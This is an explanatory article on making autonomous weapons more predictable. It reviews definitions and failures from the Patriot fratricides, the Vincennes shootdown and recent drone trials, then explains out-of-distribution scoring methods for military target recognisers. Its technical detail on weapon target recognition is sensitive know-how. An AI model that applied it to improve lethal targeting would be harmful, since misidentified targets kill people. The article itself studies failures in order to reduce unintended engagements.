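# Technical ways to make autonomous weapons more predictable

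## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to be predictable?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs rely on software that learns from examples to recognise objects in images. This software can fail on objects its training did not cover, such as an unfamiliar vehicle or a decoy, and the weapon can then attack people or things that nobody meant to attack.

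Engineers have proposed four kinds of methods to make autonomous weapons more predictable, which can mean several different things. The first helps the software detect inputs that are unlike its training data. The second improves the tests that a weapon must pass before use. The third protects the weapon's hardware and software against tampering, and the fourth processes sensor images so that real targets are easier to tell from clutter and decoys.

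### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive also known as 3000.09. No definition is universally accepted, but this one is the most commonly cited, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, uses a close variant. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a weapon with a crude design can still be highly autonomous in its targeting.

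*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, names Phalanx and Goalkeeper as early examples of autonomous weapons. Both are gun systems that defend ships against incoming projectiles. According to the ICRC, air defence systems of this general kind follow a short rule. Sensors detect an approaching object, and the control program fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within certain limits. An operator usually watches and can stop the weapon, but it still counts as autonomous under the US directive because it needs no further human input to fire.

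A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to the particular tank that the operator selected before launch. Software may handle many tasks, such as finding and tracking potential targets and timing the shot, as long as the operator chooses which targets to engage.

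The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean something like a particular formation of tanks, and expressly not a particular model of tank. A missile sent against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to search a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous. Missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the selected targets are the only ones in view when the seeker switches on.

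The number of existing autonomous weapons depends on the definition used. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets only to advise a human. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the American definitions. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy, according to a Bloomberg report published in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The January 2023 definitions may therefore no longer be in force.

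### Reliability is not predictability

Predictability is how well one can say in advance what a system will do in a particular situation. People often use the word interchangeably with "reliability", which is how rarely a system fails over many uses, but the ICRC is careful to distinguish the two.

A target recogniser is software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data. Suppose two recognisers each mislabel one object in a thousand. The first makes errors only in fog, where it mislabels one object in twenty, while the second's errors follow no known pattern. The two are equally reliable, but only the first is predictable, so a commander can avoid its errors by leaving it off in fog. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that a failure can itself be predictable.

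A little notation makes the difference exact. Let p(s) be the share of uses that take place in situation s, and f(s) the failure rate in that situation. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ p(s) · f(s)

Reliability depends only on F, whereas predictability requires knowing f(s) for each situation. The formula also shows why a good reliability score can mislead. If fog made up 2% of the trials, the first recogniser's overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. On a coast where half of all uses take place in fog, the same software would fail 2.5% of the time. The ICRC makes this point when it argues that both reliability and predictability depend on the environment and the task as well as the technical design.

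A system that rarely fails can still be unpredictable if it fails in ways nobody foresaw. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two hypothetical examples. If testing shows that a targeting camera might mistake trees for civilians, soldiers would know to look for that error. But an infrared sensor might also pick up the heat of several radiators standing close together, and the software might label them as people. If that error never came up in testing, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over. Such a sensor could have an excellent record over thousands of uses, which would make matters worse by encouraging the soldiers to trust it.

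*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats failures of this type as inevitable and impossible to anticipate, and in UNIDIR's press release Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is a little too strong if it is meant to cover every aspect of a failure. A particular failure, such as the one involving the radiators, may be unforeseeable, but the general sources of trouble are familiar. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the common ones as incomplete, poor-quality or false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Engineers can prepare for a type of failure without knowing what its next instance will be, and several of the proposed remedies depend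 on such preparation.

### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the outcome

Even a weapon that never malfunctions can be unpredictable. The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing how a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what will happen as a result of using it.

A weapon can be reliable and well understood while its effects remain unpredictable. The clearest example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be highly reliable, since it detonates whenever enough weight presses on it, and anyone can understand the mechanism, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The US directive excludes mines, but the same problem arises with a loitering weapon that attacks radars. It circles over an area, detects a particular type of radar signal, flies towards the source and explodes. The user may understand all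 of this and still not know which radar it will hit, where, when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

Better software does little to reduce this second kind of ignorance, because it concerns the world rather than the weapon. Limiting where the weapon operates and for how long helps more. According to the ICRC, armed forces have mostly used existing autonomous weapons for short periods, from fixed positions or ships, against objects and vehicles, in places with few civilians. Similarly, aircraft autopilots are easier to predict than self-driving cars because there is less variety in the sky than on a street.

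In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, UNIDIR's main study of the subject, Holland Michel (2020) argues that military AI should do what people expect of it (predictability) and do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). Spazian and colleagues, in summarising that study, add that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both vary with the surroundings and with the capacity of the people involved to understand the system. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and under what conditions. For example, a weapon may be predictable to an engineer who has worked on it for five years but unpredictable to a crew that received it last month.

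### From sensor to decision

The ICRC describes any autonomous system as a loop of sensing, "thinking" and acting. In a weapon with a target recogniser, the "thinking" part breaks down roughly into the following steps.

1. Sensing. A camera, an infrared sensor or a radar turns the scene into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the strength of each echo.
2. Detection. The software searches those numbers for regions that stand out from the background, for instance a warm patch on cool ground, and produces a list of candidates.
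3. Classification. For each candidate, the software calculates a score for every class it has (tank, lorry, bus) and usually assigns the class with the highest score.
4. Tracking. The software links detections from one moment to the next, so that it treats a moving vehicle as one object and can estimate where it is heading.
5. Decision. The software checks the object against conditions that people set beforehand: whether the class is on the target list, whether the score is high enough, whether the object lies inside the permitted area. If every condition holds, an autonomous weapon engages. A semi-autonomous one leaves the choice of target to an operator.

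Designers order the stages differently, and some merge detection with classification, but in every arrangement errors at one stage carry over to later ones. An object that the detector misses is never classified. A classifier whose only classes are tank, lorry and bus will label a tractor as one of the three, unless the designers have added a way to reject it.

The threshold in the last step is a compromise. Raising the required score reduces false alarms, in which the system labels something as a target when it is not, but it also makes the system miss more real targets. Self-driving cars have made both kinds of error. The ICRC recounts that some have braked for hazards that did not exist, and that in 2018 one failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road and killed her. Even a high score does not guarantee that a label is correct. If the software labels an object "94% pedestrian", the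 model calculated that figure, which is not a measurement of how often the model is right.

### Why a trained network is harder to predict than a rule

In the air defence example, the classification step amounts to a rule about speed and trajectory. An engineer can read the rule and work out, before any trial, how the weapon will respond to a slow aircraft or a fast one. The rule may still lead to a disaster if something harmless satisfies it. Long programs with many interacting rules are also hard to follow, and the ICRC warns that complexity makes even rule-based systems less predictable.

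A neural network, the usual tool for recognising objects in images, contains no such rule. Engineers show it many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. What the network has learned is spread across those numbers, and nobody can read it from them. The ICRC gives the example of an algorithm trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or might label a picture of a chair as a cat. More pictures of cats on chairs would not reveal the mistake. A recogniser whose training images showed tanks only in open country could go wrong in a town for the same reason.

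*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that even "frozen" systems, which no longer learn after their release, are unpredictable, for two main reasons. The training data may not represent the problem well enough, so the network has little information about whole regions of possible inputs. Or the network may overfit, matching its training examples so closely that it does very well on them and badly on anything new, like a curve that passes exactly through every point on a graph but swings wildly in between. Systems that keep learning after their release have an added layer of uncertainty.

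A frozen network is normally deterministic, so the same image produces the same answer every time. But this is of limited help in predicting its answers, because a sensor in the field hardly ever delivers the same image twice, and the only way to find out the answer for a new image is generally to run the network. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the wider difficulty a validity problem, meaning that it is becoming harder to anticipate when and where an AI system will give a valid result.

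Developers use neural networks mainly because simple rules are so limited. The air defence rule is easy to predict because the software has so little to do, and nobody knows how to write a comparably short rule that picks out a half-hidden vehicle at the edge of a wood. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) concludes that AI-powered weapons need separate regulations from conventional autonomous weapons, partly because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. The ICRC goes further and doubts whether machine learning could ever lawfully control the selection and attack of targets.

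### What counts as a failure

The US Department of Defense directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system to perform "as intended or designed". Under this definition, a network that labels a bus as a troop carrier has failed even if it is running exactly as its engineers built it, because nobody intended that result.

An unintended engagement is a narrower category than a failure. It is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The department also counts collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures never lead to an unintended engagement, such as when a missile loses its target and falls into the sea without hitting anyone.

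The department's long list of possible causes gives a fair picture of what the remedies have to cover. Better testing addresses software coding errors and malfunctions, while protection against tampering addresses cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. Image processing can partly address decoys, and software that can notice when an input is unfamiliar is meant for "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Jamming (drowning out a signal) and spoofing (imitating one) fall under more than one of these groups. The list also includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications. The four groups of remedies offer much less against these, since even a perfect target recogniser would not help an operator who misread the display.

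The Department of Defense explains that minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the objectives of the mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but would have no military use. Any technique that makes a weapon hold back when in doubt should therefore be judged by the real targets it lets go as well as the mistakes it prevents. The directive puts no number on "acceptable" and leaves oversight of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

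## How have autonomous weapons and their sensors failed so far?

The best-documented failures come from air defence, where the deaths of allied airmen and airline passengers led to official inquiries. In recent trials of drones and drone boats, the recorded failures were mostly machines that stopped, crashed or lost contact before they could engage anything.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated. Its full report is secret, but the board released a short summary.

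Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no orders to defend against aircraft. The software labelled one of the two aircraft an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. Patriot was allowed to attack both kinds of missile, so the classification errors led directly to the decision to fire.

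The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, describes the sequence of events. The battery's radar picked up an object descending towards it. The software compared the object's flight with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles and displayed it as one. Those criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the equipment to connect them to the wider air defence network was still on its way from the United States when they fired. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the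 aircraft as its flight path changed.

In the April case, the people involved did not mean to shoot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a false missile track appeared on the screens and a commander told the battery to make its launchers ready while he considered what to do. The system was in an automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

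The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance in Iraq. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. The batteries were isolated because the links that should have combined their data with other radars' data were missing or weak. Finally, the designers had built Patriot to work largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

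Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft out of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only nine missiles, so nearly one in five of its eleven engagements was a mistake. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny rate of misclassification produces a large share of wrong targets. The board still rated the missile defence a "substantial success", since all nine missile engagements succeeded or probably did.

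In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter attacked the radar in response, Fox News reported. According to the board, the aircrew believed the battery was an enemy one.

The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training, and SpaceNews read the summary as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. But the board also blamed IFF and poor communications. An operator who receives no IFF reply and has no outside information is little better able than the software to identify an aircraft.

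### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with missile control. Aegis could fire automatically, but the captain decided to fire. The engagement was therefore not autonomous, and it shows what can go wrong even when a person has the final say.

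The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The data showed that the airliner was climbing steadily and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members reported a military code, identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then told the captain that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his equipment listening for transponders near the airport after the airliner took off, and so picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

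The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted later information to fit. Fogarty's report suggests that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The large screens also showed no altitudes, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its height off a small display and compare successive readings.

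The Vincennes case suggests that leaving the decision to a human would not be enough to prevent failures like the Patriot's. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong label, but the Vincennes crew had largely correct data and overrode it with their own mistaken interpretation. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) concludes that teams of humans and machines would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. It cites aerospace research in which automation sometimes increased people's workload and left them struggling to understand what the system was doing, just when they needed to step in quickly. Operators need time and a readable display to catch errors, and both crews had little time and displays that were hard to read.

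### The drone boats that stopped

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported a failure of a more modern system, drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. According to Law in Action's retelling in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 of them in May 2025 when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The motionless boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked overnight until nine the next morning to tow them ashore.

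No boat attacked anything, and stopping is a reasonable default for a vehicle that receives a command it cannot accept. But other vessels can hit a stopped boat. Reuters reported that in a test off California two months later, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Designers who want a weapon to stop when in doubt also have to work out what it should do next.

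The Navy said it had handled the May exercise safely, but its own follow-up report was more critical, and four sailors added warnings to it. According to Law in Action, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. This complaint is more serious than the breakdown. Trials are supposed to expose faults, but they are of little use if the buyer gets a false picture of the product.

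Anduril admitted in a blog post that it fails "a lot". Its other setbacks that year were largely mechanical or aerodynamic. The Daily Upside lists an engine damaged before a test flight and an interceptor drone that crashed and started a 22-acre fire. LexisNexis' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Altius drone that fell 8,000 feet to the ground after an aircraft released it over Florida, and a second crash soon afterwards in a separate test.

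### Heat and hills in the Mojave

In July 2026 the US Army held a ten-day exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. An American regiment played the enemy and could choose its own tactics, which made the exercise harder than a scripted trial.

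ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal report on the exercise, describes how, at around 43 °C, servers overheated, batteries would not charge, and soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over faulty antennas. Strong sun forced down an Anduril drone, and its operator, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, said a gust of wind could throw it into a hillside.

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, describes how the failures arose. Bennett was flying the Bolt-M, an armed drone that could overheat if it hovered for too long while searching for targets, so he had learned to keep it moving. Other soldiers lost their connection when a drone flew behind a ridge, and some then carried the antenna uphill to restore it, although this could reveal their position. Enemy jamming disrupted the video until they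 flew the drones higher. Scouts first carried 11 batteries for one drone to an observation post, but found this exhausting and cut the number to two.

DefenseScoop reported that a water-cooled drone worked day and night, and Hürriyet Daily News reported that a Shadow drone kept its connection during an attempt to jam it. Some of the flights were short because the soldiers had to share the airspace with other aircraft. The manufacturers disputed some complaints. A spokesman for Teledyne FLIR, which made one of the drones, said that the soldiers had received very little training and raised the possibility of operator error. The Army had kept company staff out of the training area, so they could not check this.

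The exercise provides little evidence about whether software can choose the right target. Some drones could track a target automatically, but soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves from the video and decided which to strike. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* reports that soldiers flew the drones only for limited periods and did not make full use of the autonomous functions or AI tools. The failures were in power, cooling and communications.

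An earlier exercise at Fort Irwin had similar trouble. Battery problems, radio interference and a shortage of power left one unit with four working drones instead of 42 (DroneXL, 2026). Those four still helped 18 soldiers provide nearly half of the mortar targeting in an eight-day battle. DroneXL is too generous in concluding that the drones work and only the logistics around them need fixing, at least from the perspective of a commander who has to plan an attack without knowing how many drones will fly.

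### Failures that are certain but unspecified

Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* that some failures are inevitable yet impossible to anticipate, because developers build and test a system on a limited sample of data and a battlefield always produces more variety than the sample contains. The weather changes, equipment gets damaged, and the enemy deliberately creates conditions the developers did not expect.

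A simple calculation shows how failures can be certain as a group and unpredictable one by one. Suppose testing missed 500 unusual situations in which the software fails, each of which comes up once in 10,000 uses, and no two of which come up together. Nobody could say which will occur next, and planning for any particular one would seem a waste of time. But 500 in 10,000 is 5%, so one use in twenty will run into one of them. Over 100 independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is

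1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The cases above include several of the data problems that UNIDIR describes. The desert dust that soldiers had to wipe off a drone's lens would give a target recogniser poor-quality images. A drone behind a ridge sends incomplete data or none. Patriot's design did not match its use, because its software was suited to skies full of missiles but had to work among many friendly aircraft.

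But "known unknowns" is a poor description of much of what went wrong. The armed forces already knew from repeated exercises that IFF was weak. July heat in the Mojave is also predictable, although a particular drone's response to it may not be. These failures should not be excused as unforeseeable, because the armed forces had the information to prevent them, or at least to plan for them.

The 2016 UNIDIR paper gives another reason to expect accidents, unrelated to data. Autonomous weapons are likely to be complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a fault in one part immediately affects the next. Small errors can combine before anyone understands what is happening. In the Tornado case, broad criteria, a silent transponder and a missing communications link might each have been harmless alone.

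### What the public record leaves out

Nobody can use cases like these to estimate how often autonomous weapons fail. For most systems, the public hears about a crash but not about how many flights ended normally. Patriot is unusual because the board published the number of friendly flights as well as the number of mistakes. Inquiries are also more likely when the dead are allies or airline passengers than when they are people on the other side. Much of what is known about recent American trials comes from leaked documents and journalists' visits.

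The gaps in the evidence are largest for weapons used in war. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in any particular attack, or say whom they had hit, though many news outlets took the report to describe the first attack by an autonomous weapon on people. Evidence from Ukraine is more plentiful but just as selective. The Daily Upside, citing Reuters, says that Ukrainian personnel found Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation, but such complaints don't include a count of the flights that went well.

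None of the cases above involves a trained neural network attacking the wrong object. Several of the proposed remedies are designed to prevent that failure, so the evidence for them has to come mostly from experiments. The table matches the failures to four groups of remedies: detecting unfamiliar inputs, better testing, protection against tampering, and image processing. "None" marks a failure that no group addresses, although testing may still reveal it.

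| Failure | Example | Remedy among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Software puts a friendly aircraft in a target class | Patriot, 2003 | Testing with a realistic mix of friendly and enemy traffic; detection of unfamiliar inputs in some cases |
| A friendly aircraft does not answer IFF | Patriot, 2003 | None: exercises had already exposed the fault, and it needed repair |
| A battery lacks data from other radars | Patriot, 2003 | None: needs better communications |
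| Operators trust a wrong label | Patriot, 2003 | None: needs better training and displays |
| Operators misread correct data | USS Vincennes, 1988 | None: needs better training and displays |
| Vehicles reject commands and stop | Drone boats, 2025 | Testing |
| Equipment overheats or batteries run out | Mojave, 2026 | None: needs better cooling and power supplies |
| Hills block the radio link | Mojave, 2026 | None: needs better links, or a safe response to losing them |
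| The enemy jams signals | Mojave, 2026; Ukraine | Testing under jamming, in part |
| A recogniser meets an unfamiliar object | No case above | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| A recogniser mistakes clutter or a decoy for a target | Wartime decoys | Image processing, in part |
| Someone alters the hardware or software | Risk shown by captured drones and cyber-security audits | Protection against tampering |

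## Can a target recogniser notice that it is seeing something unfamiliar?

A target recogniser can sometimes detect that an image is unfamiliar. Engineers can add a score that measures how closely a new image resembles the training data, and program the recogniser to reject any image that scores badly. In tests on radar images, such scores have detected inputs that look nothing like the training data, such as random noise. They have been much worse at detecting unfamiliar types of ship, which look a lot like familiar ones. Detecting lookalikes matters more for a weapon, because on a battlefield it is much more likely to encounter tractors and lorries than random noise.

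An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs in a relevant way from the training data. A system abstains if it does not classify or act because its confidence or familiarity score is too low.

### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

For each image, a neural network classifier calculates one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. A function called softmax then converts the logits f₁, f₂, …, f_K into confidences:

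p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The confidences always add up to 1, so a network trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and buses divides all its confidence among those three, even when it is shown a tractor. A confidence of 0.99 in "tank" means only that the evidence for a tank is much stronger than the evidence for a lorry or a bus.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closed-set assumption, which is that a system will meet the same classes of object in use as in its training data. The paper gives the example of a driving system trained on city streets that meets a kangaroo.

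Designers could add a class called "other". The network would then learn to recognise the "other" objects the designers had collected, but it could still classify an unfamiliar object as a tank.

### New objects and new conditions

An unfamiliar image may show a new kind of object, such as the tractor, or a familiar kind under new conditions, such as a tank in snow. Researchers call a change that brings in new classes of object semantic shift, and a change in appearance alone covariate shift. Both alter the mix of images, but only semantic shift alters the mix of classes.

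Ideally, a recogniser would refuse to name the tractor but still recognise the snowy tank. Most work on OOD detection deals only with new classes, and some researchers defend this by arguing that a good classifier should cope with new conditions anyway. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that such classifiers probably don't exist yet, since so many people are still working on that problem.

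Results on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) support them. SAR combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on SAR images of 40 types of civilian vehicle and varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. In one experiment, the training data showed 30 of the types at both 15° and 60°, but the other 10 only at 15°. Shaya then tested the network on images taken at 60°, and repeated the experiment until every type had been among the 10 shown only at 15° in training.

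The network recognised only 9.0% of the images of the missing vehicles, and labelled 89.5% of them as one of the 30 types that had training images at 60°. When the training data contained no images at 60° for any vehicle, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding them for most of the vehicles made the results worse for the rest. Shaya suspects that the network had learned to associate the general look of a steep image with the vehicles in its steep training images. When the gap in angle was 15°, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

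Shaya describes these mistakes as "confident", but the study records only the labels the network chose, not its confidence in them. The study shows how a classifier behaves when it cannot reject an input. A familiarity score might have caught some of the errors.

Changing the sensor can be just as damaging. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on images from one radar satellite and tested them on sharper images from another. One classifier called practically everything a cargo ship, so it recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers, but its overall accuracy was still 64%.

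### Scores based on the outputs

The simplest familiarity score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest of the confidences:

S_softmax(x) = max_k p_k

If it falls below a threshold, the system abstains. An alternative is the energy score, which uses the same logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

Botschen (2025) explains in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* that energy should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Reversing the sign gives the log-sum-exp, which is easier to follow because a higher value means a more familiar input.

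Suppose a network that knows tanks, lorries and buses produces the following logits, which are invented for illustration:

| Object | Logits (tank, lorry, bus) | Highest softmax | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (familiar) | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | 8.0 |
| Tractor (unfamiliar) | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 6.0 |
| Mobile crane (unfamiliar) | 9, 1, 0 | 0.9995 | 9.0 |

The tank and the tractor get nearly the same softmax score, and a threshold of 0.99 would accept both. A threshold of 7 on the log-sum-exp score would accept the tank and reject the tractor.

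The reason is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Taking logarithms gives

log(max p_k) = max f_k − log Σ_k exp(f_k)

Adding 5 to every logit raises the log-sum-exp by 5 but leaves the softmax confidence unchanged, because softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. The log-sum-exp therefore reflects the total strength of the evidence, which is often lower for unfamiliar objects.

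But energy also fails when an unfamiliar object produces logits as high as a familiar one's. If the network relies on long, straight shapes to tell tanks from lorries and buses, the crane's long boom could produce a higher tank logit than a real tank does. The crane would then score as the most familiar of the three objects. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold high enough to reject the crane would also reject the tank.

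### Scores based on distance

Before it calculates the logits, a network converts the image into a longer list of numbers called features. The network that Rainey and colleagues used has 256 of them. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so engineers can represent each image as a point, z, and measure its distance from the training images.

The simplest method takes the average position μ_c of each class in the training data and finds the distance to the nearest one:

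s(x) = min_c ‖z − μ_c‖

The Mahalanobis distance refines this by allowing for how widely the features normally vary:

D(x) = min_c √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the features and how they vary together. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 unit within a class and another, unrelated to it, by 4 units. An object 4 units from the average along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 4, which is very unusual, while one 4 units away along the second has a distance of 1, which is ordinary.

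Both methods work best if each class forms a single compact cloud. A class may instead form several clumps, for example because a vehicle looks different from the front and the side. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption by comparing the new image with individual training images:

r_k(x) = ‖z̄ − z̄_(k)‖

where z̄ is the feature list scaled to length 1, and z̄_(k) is the k-th closest training image. To set the threshold, an engineer calculates the same distance for every training image and chooses a value that, say, only 1% of them exceed. The system then refuses any new image that lies further out.

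### Training with outliers

All of these scores can be added to a finished classifier. Outlier exposure changes the training instead, by including images that belong to none of the classes. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2023 SAR paper, gives the recipe: the target for a normal image is full confidence in the right class, while the target for an outlier is equal confidence in every class. With three classes, that is a third each. The training procedure then minimises

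L = E_known[−log p_y] + λ · E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k]

where y is the correct class and λ sets how much weight the outliers receive.

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, made the training task harder by altering each outlier in the way most likely to mislead the network. On SAMPLE, a set of simulated and real SAR images of military vehicles, their method nearly doubled out-of-distribution (OOD) detection performance "in key settings". This was an early demonstration that a radar recogniser could be trained to give less confident answers about unfamiliar objects, although nearly doubling performance could still leave it mediocre if it was poor to begin with.

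Outlier exposure works only to the extent that the outliers represent what the weapon will encounter. Training with civilian lorries as outliers may make the network less confident about other lorries without changing its response to a combine harvester. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) points out that nobody can specify the number and type of unknown targets on a battlefield in advance, and concludes that operators cannot keep recalibrating a threshold for each case.

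### How many unfamiliar vehicles would get through?

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a score works. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the two the wrong way round.

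AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a weapon has to use a single one. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar objects that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar objects pass. *SASep* (2025), a paper on recognising 3D shapes, reports FPR95 alongside AUROC because it shows how often unfamiliar objects are given known labels.

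Suppose 1,000 vehicles travel along a road. A hundred are military vehicles of types in the training data, and 900 are civilian vehicles of types that are not. All of the recogniser's classes are military, so it gives every vehicle it accepts a military label. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

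where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a. Real scores are less tidy, but the formulas give a rough idea of what an AUROC means in vehicles. In every row below, the recogniser also accepts 95 of the 100 military vehicles.

| AUROC | FPR95 | Civilian vehicles accepted, out of 900 | Civilian share of all vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 855 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 680 | 88% |
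| 0.88 | 49% | 444 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 223 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 45 | 32% |

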